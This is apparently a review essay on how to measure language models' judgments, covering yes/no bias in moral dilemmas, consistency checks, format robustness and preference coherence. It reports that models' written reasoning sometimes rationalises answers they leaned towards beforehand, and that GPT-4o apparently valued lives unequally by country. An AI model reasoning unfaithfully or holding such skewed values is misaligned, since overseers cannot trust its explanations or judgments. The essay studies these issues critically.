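*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) did this on a large scale. It used 20 dilemmas, nearly all taken word for word from the material Cheung and colleagues used, on subjects such as assisted suicide, paying a ransom and killing a tyrant. In each, one option breaks a moral rule or causes harm for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the models could reason before answering, and made 1.35 million calls, each in a fresh conversation. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18.

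The basic tool is a pair of questions that differ in one word: "Do you APPROVE" of the harmful course, and "Do you OPPOSE" it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the course when endorsing it means saying "yes", and p₋ the probability that it endorses the course when this means saying "no". Huang then calculates

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first number, z, estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against the course) to +1 (always for it). It is unrelated to the z in signal detection. The second number is the bias, from −1 (the model always says no) to +1 (it always says yes).

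If a model says yes to "approve?" with probability 0.9 and yes to "oppose?" with probability 0.7, then p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.3, because saying no to "oppose?" endorses the course. The stance is 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2 and the bias is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Someone who asked only "Do you approve?" would record strong approval, although the model leans only slightly that way. A consistent model with the same first answer would say yes to "oppose?" with probability 0.1, which gives a stance of 0.8 and no bias.

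The bias could still come from the word or its position, because a prompt that ends "Answer ONLY with yes or no" puts "no" last. Huang therefore also ran every pair with the order reversed. Half the sum of the biases from the two orders is the effect of the word, because the word stays the same when its position changes, and half their difference is the effect of position.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias in the study, at −0.91 with "yes" printed first. This means it answered "no" about 95% of the time across the two wordings, whatever its view of the dilemmas. The reported word and position effects imply a bias of about −0.49 with "no" printed first:

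word = (−0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = −0.70

position = (−0.91 + 0.49) / 2 = −0.21

Sonnet's bias therefore came mostly from a preference for the word "no", and partly from a preference for whichever option came last. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar bias of −0.74, split more evenly between word and position. The size of Sonnet's bias is uncertain, because many of its replies were not a plain yes or no and Huang could use only 43% of the planned comparisons.

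### A bias that does not show up in yes and no

Even the word effect mixes two things, since "yes" is both a particular word and an affirmative verdict. A model might tend to affirm regardless of which word it has to use. To separate the two, Huang replaced the words with letters. A prompt might ask "Do you APPROVE" of the course and tell the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Huang independently varied the verb, which letter meant yes, and which answer came first, giving eight versions of each question.

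Each reply scores +1 if it means yes and −1 if it means no. Huang calls the average over all eight versions verdict attachment. Each letter and position stands for "yes" in half the versions, so a preference for "B" or for the first line cancels out. An opinion about the dilemma cancels too, since it should produce a yes to one verb and a no to the other. Reversing the sign of the scores in the "oppose" versions before averaging gives the stance instead. The letter and position effects come from similar averages.

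Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment was close to zero (+0.04), which fits a bias towards a word. It also leaned towards the letter "B" by about 0.40, but this doesn't affect the verdict figure because "B" meant yes as often as no.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning gave the opposite result. With yes and no, its bias was −0.08, indistinguishable from zero, and an evaluator who only asked both ways would have ranked it among the least biased models. With letters, its verdict attachment was +0.42, the highest of any configuration. Given its average stance of about −0.28, it therefore affirmed about 57% of the "approve" questions and 85% of the "oppose" questions. In a consistent model, the two figures would add to 100%. The attachment also appeared when Huang used other labels, such as numbers or plus and minus signs.

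It is less clear why the yes/no version shows no effect, since a general pull towards affirming should produce extra yeses there too. If the effects simply add up, the word "no" must pull Luna about as strongly in the other direction, cancelling the first pull. Or the attachment may arise only when Luna has to translate its answer into a label. The letter experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

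The result also depends on how the questioner reverses the question. "Oppose" is not a perfect opposite of "approve", since a person can do neither. Huang repeated the experiment on three configurations with pairs that ask about one course of action and then about the alternative, like the questions about leaving the call and staying on it. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with a margin of error that includes zero, and its pull towards the word "no" grew from almost nothing (−0.03) to −0.29. Random variation between runs was much too small to explain the change. Sonnet 4.5's pull towards "no" grew slightly, to −0.96. Sonnet 4.5's strong pull towards "no" is therefore a safer finding than Luna's attachment to affirming, which may largely be an effect of the approve/oppose wording.

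Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models gave different moral judgements when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They argued that conclusions from earlier experiments of this kind no longer hold.

No single correction would work for all of Huang's models. Claude Sonnet 5 had a verdict attachment of +0.26 without reasoning, and it favoured the word "yes", unlike the older Sonnet. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases with its reasoning at the maximum. All 23 configurations had at least one measurable bias, but in three of them the effects were too small to remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

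### Does reasoning help?

Letting a model reason before it answers often reduces its bias, if it actually does reason. With a budget of 8,000 tokens for reasoning, Sonnet 4.5's bias shrank from −0.91 to about −0.2. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 also improved by around 0.3 when they reasoned.

Other models improved only in part. Maximum reasoning nearly removed Sonnet 4.6's position bias, from −0.13 to −0.02, but its bias toward the word "no" remained. GPT-5.4 mini started with almost no yes/no bias (+0.01), but the bias rose to +0.19 at low reasoning effort and was still +0.11 at high effort. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22, but its yes/no bias stayed the same at all three settings, so checking only the yes/no questions would have missed the effect of reasoning.

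The user's effort setting is also a weak indicator of how much the model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99% of calls and Luna used none on 61%. Studies that compare "reasoning" with "no reasoning" need to report how much the model wrote.

### Why easy questions hide the bias

Wording matters most when the model has no strong view. Huang describes this with a standard S-shaped curve:

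p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, measured separately with ratings, m is how far the wording shifts the model, and s is how gradually its answers change as its stance changes.

Suppose m and s are both 0.2. On a dilemma where the model is undecided (θ = 0), p₊ is 0.73 and p₋ is 0.27, a bias of 0.46. On a dilemma where it strongly favours the course (θ = 0.8), the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, a bias of 0.04. The wording has the same strength in both cases, but the bias is smaller in the second because the model has little doubt about its answer.

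A small average bias can therefore mean that the test contained few questions that were difficult for that model. Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near its point of indecision, and the curve suggests sizeable biases that were hidden by averaging in the other fifteen. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had seventeen near that point and still showed almost no bias toward "yes" or "no", which is much better evidence of robustness than Gemini's small average.

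Huang also used the curve and Haiku's results on the original dilemmas to predict the model's biases on ten new ones. The predicted word bias was −0.44, against an observed −0.49, and the predicted position bias was −0.37, against an observed −0.32. But the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, and for position, assuming that the old average still applied would have been more accurate. The curve helps explain why bias appears on some questions and not others, but evaluators can't yet use it to identify which answers to distrust.

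### Asking without a yes or no

Repeating the same question is a poor remedy, because more repetitions would mostly measure the same biased answer more precisely. When Huang repeated rating questions in identical words, 40% of the sets of repeats gave the same answer every time. In a typical configuration, chance differences between repeats accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between versions. Huang tried three ways of changing the question instead.

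One was to ask the model to rate how acceptable each course was, on scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, in separate conversations. The 24 versions of the question differed in their wording, the direction of the scale and the course to be rated. Subtracting the average rating of one course from that of the other gives a stance between −1 and +1. Equivalent versions typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21, whereas the yes/no biases reached 0.9.

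Ratings could also detect real differences of opinion. In a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash favoured the harmful course (+0.99), which most other models firmly rejected. It did so whichever way the scale ran, and chose the same course when it answered in prose. But ratings still depend on wording, especially on whether the question uses "acceptable", "right" or "should". They also have no common unit across models, so a stance of 0.4 in one model is not necessarily stronger than 0.3 in another.

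Another remedy is to keep the yes/no questions but average over balanced versions, as in the stance z. This is the easiest remedy to add to an existing test, but it requires two to eight times as many questions. It fails when the bias is overwhelming. A model that answers "no" to everything gets a stance of exactly zero on every dilemma, which looks like indifference but contains no information about its views. Balancing also requires a convincing opposite for each question, and Luna's results show how much can depend on which opposite is chosen.

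The third approach removes the answer format altogether. Huang asked the models to say in their own words what they would do, and told them not to answer with yes, no or a letter. A separate judge model then recorded which course each reply had chosen, or that it had made no clear commitment, without having to decide what was right.

Two judges from different model families read the replies and agreed on 99.3% of those that both scored. Both found a clear choice in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies. All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply contained a clear choice, not which choice it was. Swapping the order of the judge's options in 2,257 comparisons reversed no decisions.

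For each model, the stances from free text also correlated closely with those from ratings across the dilemmas (typically 0.87), and equally closely with those from balanced yes/no questions. This is good evidence that the three methods measure something in common. The high agreement between judges shows only that the replies were easy to classify, which could be true even if the replies were biased. The prompt also told the model that it had to decide, so a clear choice does not prove a settled view. Testing for a settled view would require a neutral option.

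Huang's evidence comes from familiar dilemmas, each with two clearly described courses of action. The models may have seen some of these dilemmas in training. Free-text replies would be harder to classify where the possible answers are less distinct. There were signs of this when Huang classified 120 mostly borderline replies by hand, without seeing the judges' decisions. Huang almost always agreed with the judges on which course a reply had chosen, but on whether it had chosen one at all, Huang agreed with one judge 88% of the time and with the other 78%. Huang recommends passing borderline replies to a person instead of forcing them into one of the two categories.

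## When does a right choice show understanding?

A model can pick the right answer because of a clue in the options or a bias towards one word, so a single right answer is weak evidence of understanding. Researchers get better evidence by asking more questions. For testing purposes, a model counts as understanding an idea if it can apply the idea to new cases, answers logically linked questions consistently, and keeps its answer when the format changes. Passing these tests doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether the model comprehends anything.

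### Defining a concept and using it

Teachers often treat a good definition as a sign that a student has understood. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make that mistake both when defining a haiku and in every haiku they write.

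An interpretation of a concept marks each possible definition or example as valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if their interpretation of the concept is entirely correct. Passing a keystone therefore proves that a person understands the concept, but a model might pass and still get the concept wrong elsewhere, because it might hold an interpretation that no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding".

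In one study, seven models were first tested on their understanding of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, by being asked to define them. They got 94.2% of the definitions right. For each concept a model defined correctly, it then had to judge whether examples were genuine, write examples under set constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

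On average, the models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misjudged about 28% of the examples, but the researchers published this rate as 0.55 because they doubled it so that 1 would mean chance performance. On the writing tasks, failures ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

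*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The experiment had no human comparison group, so nobody knows how often people who gave a correct definition would have failed the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people make them. Some evidence also suggests that people's errors are less distinctive than the theory requires. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in everyday problems about cause and effect led people and models to fail in similar ways, although those problems did not involve defining anything.

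A definition may be too easy a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues added correctly judged examples to it, but models that passed this longer keystone were only modestly better at answering ten further questions. Getting all ten right is a demanding standard, though, since a model that answers 90% of such questions correctly will do so only 35% of the time.

### Asking the question in reverse

If two places are at different latitudes, a model that answers "no" to both "Is A south of B?" and "Is B south of A?" contradicts itself. A tester can see this without knowing which place is further south. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used 4,834 pairs of questions like these about places, books, films and people, mostly obscure ones. Each model reasoned in writing and answered every question ten times.

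In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked 200 times whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, and 200 times whether the salt flat is south of the river. It correctly answered no to the first question 99% of the time, and one reply explained that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. But it also answered no to the second question 63% of the time, incorrectly. One of these replies argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

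The researchers counted a pair as a failure only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers across all questions of that type had to lean towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5%. And it had to do worse on the version whose right answer went against that lean. The table gives the failure rates for twelve of the models.

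| Model | Pairs that failed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short reasoning budget | 0.04% |

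Even the best of these models are now well behind the frontier. The differences between them also mean little, because one of the researchers rechecked 300 pairs and judged 2% of them ambiguous. That much ambiguity could explain a rate of 0.3%, but not one of 13%.

A low rate of inconsistency doesn't show that a model knows the facts, since a model that always placed Argentina north of India would also be consistent. More reasoning didn't always help. With a short reasoning budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes declined to answer for lack of information. With the largest budget, it made up reasons for an answer instead, and its rate of inconsistency rose to 0.25%.

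Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that models lean towards an answer first and then find reasons for it. For example, models sometimes gave the same film different release dates in two versions of a question, which led to the same answer both times. Another possible explanation is that the wording changed which facts a model recalled. Measurements of the models' internal activity detected part of the bias before the reasoning began, which supports the first explanation but doesn't prove it.

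### Logic, or a habit of saying yes

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tests newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, on inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, "Savir must be at the party" implies that Savir is probably there, but "Savir might be at the party" does not. The 14,320 prompts cover valid and invalid inferences, in both positive and negated wording ("Is it true that…?" and "Is it false that…?").

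To separate competence from answer bias, Hasan and colleagues calculate accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no". Let V₊ and V₋ be a model's accuracy on valid inferences in positive and negated wording, and I₊ and I₋ its accuracy on invalid ones. Then

accuracy on "yes" = (V₊ + I₋) / 2

accuracy on "no" = (V₋ + I₊) / 2

The lower of the two is the "competence floor". A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0%, and one that flips a coin has a floor of 50%. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, gives the floor without the negated questions.

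| Model | Overall accuracy | Floor | Floor, positive wording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.8% | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.1% | 64.2% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.6% | 57.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.6% | 45.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 54.8% | 9.5% | 3.0% |

The smallest Qwen model answered "yes" to almost everything, which its overall accuracy doesn't show. Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 50%, and Hasan and colleagues conclude that models don't make these inferences reliably.

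That is convincing for the weaker models. For Gemma 4 and Opus 4.7, most of the shortfall comes from negated questions, and some of those are poorly worded. Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", and 17.5% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Guessing would give about 50%, so Sonnet must usually have read the second wording as asking the opposite. Many people would do the same, since "Is it not correct that…?" often invites agreement.

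Some answers in the key are also doubtful. One item gives the premise that Savir might be at the party, then asks, "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The key's answer is "yes", but the premise doesn't settle whether it is probable, so a careful reasoner would want a neutral option.

One apparent inconsistency in Sonnet's answers may be reasonable. If two things are each probable, it doesn't follow that both together are probable. Sonnet rejected this inference 96% of the time when the premises were about two people going to a party, but only 56% of the time when they said that one person would probably attend an event and would probably give a presentation. Anyone who gives a presentation at an event normally attends it, so in that case the combination is about as likely as the presentation alone.

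The researchers also turned reasoning off, or set it as low as possible, on the models that allowed it, so their results may not hold for models that reason before answering.

### When a wrong answer hides knowledge

The opposite error is to conclude from a wrong judgement that a model lacks the knowledge. Linguists noticed this risk early, because there are two ways to test a model's grammar. They can ask whether "Every child have studied" is a good English sentence. Or they can skip the question and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to that sentence and to "Every child has studied":

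D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

If D is positive, the model assigns a higher probability to the first sentence. The two sentences should differ as little as possible, because length or an unusual topic can also make a sentence less probable.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared measuring probabilities with asking questions on six models, the newest from the GPT-3.5 series. Measuring probabilities nearly always gave more right answers. Models that beat chance on single sentences did even better when they were shown both sentences together. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about language doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, because the model may be unable to report what it knows.

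In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Models with at least 70 billion parameters scored better when asked directly than when judged by their probabilities, while smaller models scored better on probabilities. Both methods gave high accuracy, but they agreed only weakly (Cohen's κ of about 0.25), so a model that got an item wrong under one method often got it right under the other. Hu and Levy's warning about wrong answers therefore still applies.

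Song and colleagues also tested whether the models were reporting on their own sense of grammar. If they were, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model, such as one that differs only in its random starting values. They found no such advantage. A model's answers about grammar therefore seem to draw on knowledge partly separate from what it uses to write. Outsiders can't repeat this comparison on most commercial models because the companies don't release the necessary probabilities.

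A model's written explanation can also show knowledge that its verdict doesn't. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) gave models 4,618 definitions from an international standard, along with altered versions that lacked a phrase or had key words replaced. The models had to say whether each definition was correct and explain why. The last column gives d′, a measure of discrimination calculated from the other two columns.

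| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Altered definitions rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 0.8 |

Most of the models rejected nearly every definition. Opus accepted far more correct definitions than GPT-5.2 with reasoning did, but was slightly worse at telling correct definitions from altered ones.

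The researchers then read 200 explanations from each model. In 62% of the cases where GPT-5.2 with reasoning wrongly rejected a definition, its criticism was accurate but applied a stricter standard than the answer key. Opus had detected the problem in 62% of the cases where it wrongly accepted an altered definition. One altered definition described spare parts that stay idle "until a failure occurs", omitting the original's "in a primary element". GPT-5.2 accepted it but supplied the missing idea in its explanation, so it gave the wrong verdict even though it had the term's meaning right.

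Models could also reach right verdicts for bad reasons. In four of the six models, 16% to 20% of correct acceptances came with a faulty explanation.

Many of the rejections might be due to the published prompt, which has a place for the definition but none for the term it defines. If the models never saw the term, they had to guess what each definition was meant to define. Some of the altered definitions were also only slightly incomplete, so a reasonable person might accept them.

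### The same question in other formats

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three wordings right. They then divided the number of questions solved in all four formats by the number solved in at least one.

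Before extra training, GLM4-9B, a small open model, solved only 12.08% of the questions in all four formats. Training on all the formats raised this to 19.61%, a 62% increase. Among questions the model solved in at least one format, the share it solved in all four rose by 35%. This increase was smaller because the trained model also solved more questions in at least one format. Format consistency is therefore partly a skill that models can learn. Extra training on multiple-choice questions alone mainly improved multiple-choice scores, while rewriting about 30% of the training questions was often enough to get most of the benefit of training on all the formats.

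The ratio probably makes models look less consistent than they are. A model that guesses blindly will solve the true/false format half the time and a four-option format about 16% of the time, so it will solve at least one of the two on about 58% of questions. Those lucky guesses count as questions the model can answer. Human checkers also judged that about 8% of a sample of rewritten questions no longer had the same answer.

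Changing the format can also make a task harder, or just less natural. Besides the gaps on MMLU and HellaSwag, Lee and colleagues found that models scored 77.8% by letter and 41.5% by the full text of the option on the harder ARC questions, but 60.3% and 78.0% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical tasks. Showing the models up to ten solved examples helped most with the format that suited the task less, but usually didn't close the gap. A low score in one format therefore needs checking in another before it is taken as evidence of ignorance.

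### One comparison, four questions

A few linked questions can add a lot, as shown by one of Arcuschin and colleagues' comparisons, between the areas of Lota, Chile, and Buffalo, New York. According to the answer key, Buffalo is larger.

1. Does Lota have a larger area than Buffalo? (No)
2. Does Buffalo have a larger area than Lota? (Yes)
3. Does Lota have a smaller area than Buffalo? (Yes)
4. Does Buffalo have a smaller area than Lota? (No)

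Suppose a tester asks only question 2, and the model says "yes". It may know the answer, but several habits would produce the same reply. There are sixteen possible sets of answers to the four questions, and eight of them follow a simple rule:

| Answers to 1, 2, 3, 4 | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|
| No, yes, yes, no | The model takes Buffalo to be larger |
| Yes, no, no, yes | The model takes Lota to be larger |
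| Yes, yes, yes, yes | It always says "yes" |
| No, no, no, no | It always says "no" |
| Yes, no, yes, no | It says "yes" when the question names Lota first |
| No, yes, no, yes | It says "yes" when the question names Buffalo first |
| Yes, yes, no, no | It says "yes" to "larger" |
| No, no, yes, yes | It says "yes" to "smaller" |

In the other eight sets, one answer is out of line with the remaining three, which suggests a slip or a guess.

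Four of the rules in the table give "yes" to question 2. Question 1 rules out two of them, but it doesn't rule out the habit of saying "yes" whenever Buffalo comes first. A model with that habit gets questions 1 and 2 right and questions 3 and 4 wrong. Its answers look consistent within each pair, and the contradiction appears only when the tester compares the pairs. A model that guesses blindly gets question 2 right half the time and all four questions right one time in sixteen.

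Only the first two rows are consistent, and the tester can see that without knowing which place is larger. The tester needs an answer key to know which of those two rows is correct. Even four right answers don't show how the model reached them, so the tester might next ask for each area in square kilometres, with no options. If the model then gives Lota the larger figure, its four answers agreed with each other but not with the areas it gave.

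## Do forced choices show stable preferences?

Preferences have no correct answers, so testers check whether a model's choices are consistent. A model that picks a holiday over a car, and a car over a bicycle, should also pick the holiday over the bicycle.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this idea on a large scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or some AIs becoming citizens of Japan. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". The replies are stated preferences, because the choices had no consequences.

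### From pairs to a ranking

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about a sample, favouring pairs that seemed close in value. They usually asked each question ten times, showed each pair in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the value of an outcome x as a number that varies from one question to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ_x and variance s_x². The probability that the language model picks x over y is

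P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(s_x² + s_y²))

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(2) = 0.98. A program searches for the means and variances that best fit the observed choices.

Suppose a model picks the fall in poverty over $10,000 in 84% of trials, and $10,000 over the kayak in 84% of trials. Suppose also that every outcome has a variance of 0.5, so the square root in the formula equals 1. Each 84% then implies a gap of 1 between two means. Only the gaps matter, so we can set the mean for the money to 0, which puts the fall in poverty at 1 and the kayak at −1. That gap of 2 implies that the model should pick the fall in poverty over the kayak 98% of the time.

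The 98% is a held-out prediction, made about a pair that the tester did not use to fit the ranking. If the model usually picked the kayak instead, its choices would form a cycle, and no set of means could match all three majorities. Choices are transitive if they contain no cycles, so a model that picks x over y and y over z also picks x over z. A model that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples.

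In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were cycles. As models grew, the fitted rankings predicted held-out choices more accurately, and the models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models become more capable. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that rankings fitted to later models also predicted held-out choices, with accuracy above 85% in all 28 combinations of model and subject.

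But coherence alone doesn't show that a model values anything. A model that always picked the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, and its ranking would predict every held-out choice. Robustness checks make such a shallow rule unlikely for GPT-4o. Its utilities stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels or placed the questions after long software logs, though every variation still forced a choice.

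Mazeika and colleagues also treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness. In decision theory, preferences are complete if, for every pair of outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. Consistent indifference therefore satisfies completeness as well as a decisive preference does. Completeness fails when a model has no view on how two outcomes compare, but a test can't detect this if the only permitted answers are "A" and "B".

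### Stricter tests of consistency

Counting cycles ignores how much more often the model picked one outcome than the other. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time must pick x over z at least 80% of the time.

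The researchers asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair within sets of 50 jokes, cities, radioactive isotopes and people whom a runaway car might hit. In nearly every case, the choices broke the condition by more than random noise around a single ranking could explain. The violations remained when the researchers kept the wording and order of the questions fixed.

Chawla and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single noisy ranking, including a Thurstonian model, can explain such choices. The condition holds if the noise is the same for every outcome, but Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance. In the example above, raising the kayak's variance to 8.5 leaves the ranking unchanged. The model still picks the fall in poverty over the money 84% of the time, but picks it over the kayak only 75% of the time, which breaks the condition.

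Real cycles in a model's choices are harder to reconcile with a single ranking. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, chose to have the car sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may draw on several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose it uses each of these a third of the time:

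- x, then y, then z
- y, then z, then x
- z, then x, then y

Suppose a model answers each question from one of three rankings, chosen at random with equal probability. The first ranks x above y above z, the second y above z above x, and the third z above x above y. The model will pick x over y, y over z and z over x, each two-thirds of the time. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described the same paradox in voting. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for the isotopes and the car dilemmas.

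Chawla and colleagues found extra rankings for both moral and factual questions. They take those for moral questions as a sign of several value systems within one model, and call those for factual questions "structured confusion". For example, DeepSeek R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. The choices alone don't rule out confusion in the moral questions too. The number of rankings also varied by subject. Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking for the car dilemmas and about three for the jokes.

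In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested choices at the level of single tokens. A language model converts scores for tokens into probabilities with a formula that economists also use to describe how people's utilities relate to their choices. Economists have to estimate a person's utilities from many choices, but anyone can read an open-weight model's scores directly.

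Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk, and answered with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster checked whether the choices met six conditions that should hold if the scores behave like stable utilities.

| Condition | What the test required | Range of scores (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the listed letters | 0.76 to 1.00 |
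| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk wins | 1.00 for all |
| Continuity | The choice passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.00 where tested |
| Transitivity | Choices between three portfolios form no cycle | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to win | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.12 to 0.92 |

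Some of these tests are easier to pass than their names suggest. The completeness test measures whether the model follows the answer format, not whether it has a view on every pair. The continuity test checks only that the preferred portfolio changes somewhere along the path, so a model whose preference changed abruptly would pass. The low reflexivity scores reflect position bias, which the researchers averaged out before running most of the other tests.

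The independence score is 2/(1 + r), where r is the factor by which the odds change. Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.12 corresponds to a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's 0.92 to about 1.2. A factor of 15 turns an even choice into a 94% preference, but if the odds were already 10,000 to 1, the model would still make the same choice. The order of a model's preferences was thus much more stable than their strength, and the instability affects choices mainly when two options are close.

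Portfolios described by two numbers are also easier to rank consistently than, say, human lives, and the models could not reason before choosing. Reasoning may improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study that found widespread violations of the standard conditions for choices between gambles, but substantially fewer when models used more reasoning tokens.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

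The best-known claim in *Utility Engineering* depends on the strength of preferences as well as their order. Mazeika and colleagues varied how many people were saved and which country they came from, then fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of lives, a is how quickly utility rises with N, and b is the utility of a single life. The exchange rate between lives in two countries is the ratio of the numbers of lives that have equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued lives in Pakistan above those in China, and lives in China above those in the United States.

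A model that leans only moderately towards one country can have an extreme exchange rate if it responds weakly to how many people are saved, that is, if a is small. When two countries have the same a, the rate is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). With a gap b₁ − b₂ of 0.46, the rate is 1.6 lives for one if a is 1, and ten for one if a is 0.2. In both cases, with variances of 0.5, the model picks the favoured country 68% of the time when the numbers are equal.

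Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the inequality between countries came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, using the same 11 countries and sampling temperature as the original study. One version of the question had a four-point scale, from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B". The other added "No preference" in the middle.

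They asked about all 55 pairs of countries in both orders, three times each, for 330 answers per scale. They converted the answers to scores between 0 and 1 and averaged them for each country. The four-point scale produced a ranking of countries. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o answered "No preference" every time, so every country scored 0.50.

This shows that the ranking appears only when the model has to take a side. It doesn't directly test the exchange rates, because Khan and colleagues never varied the number of lives. They also averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves, a difference they acknowledge, and they tested only one model, which is now old.

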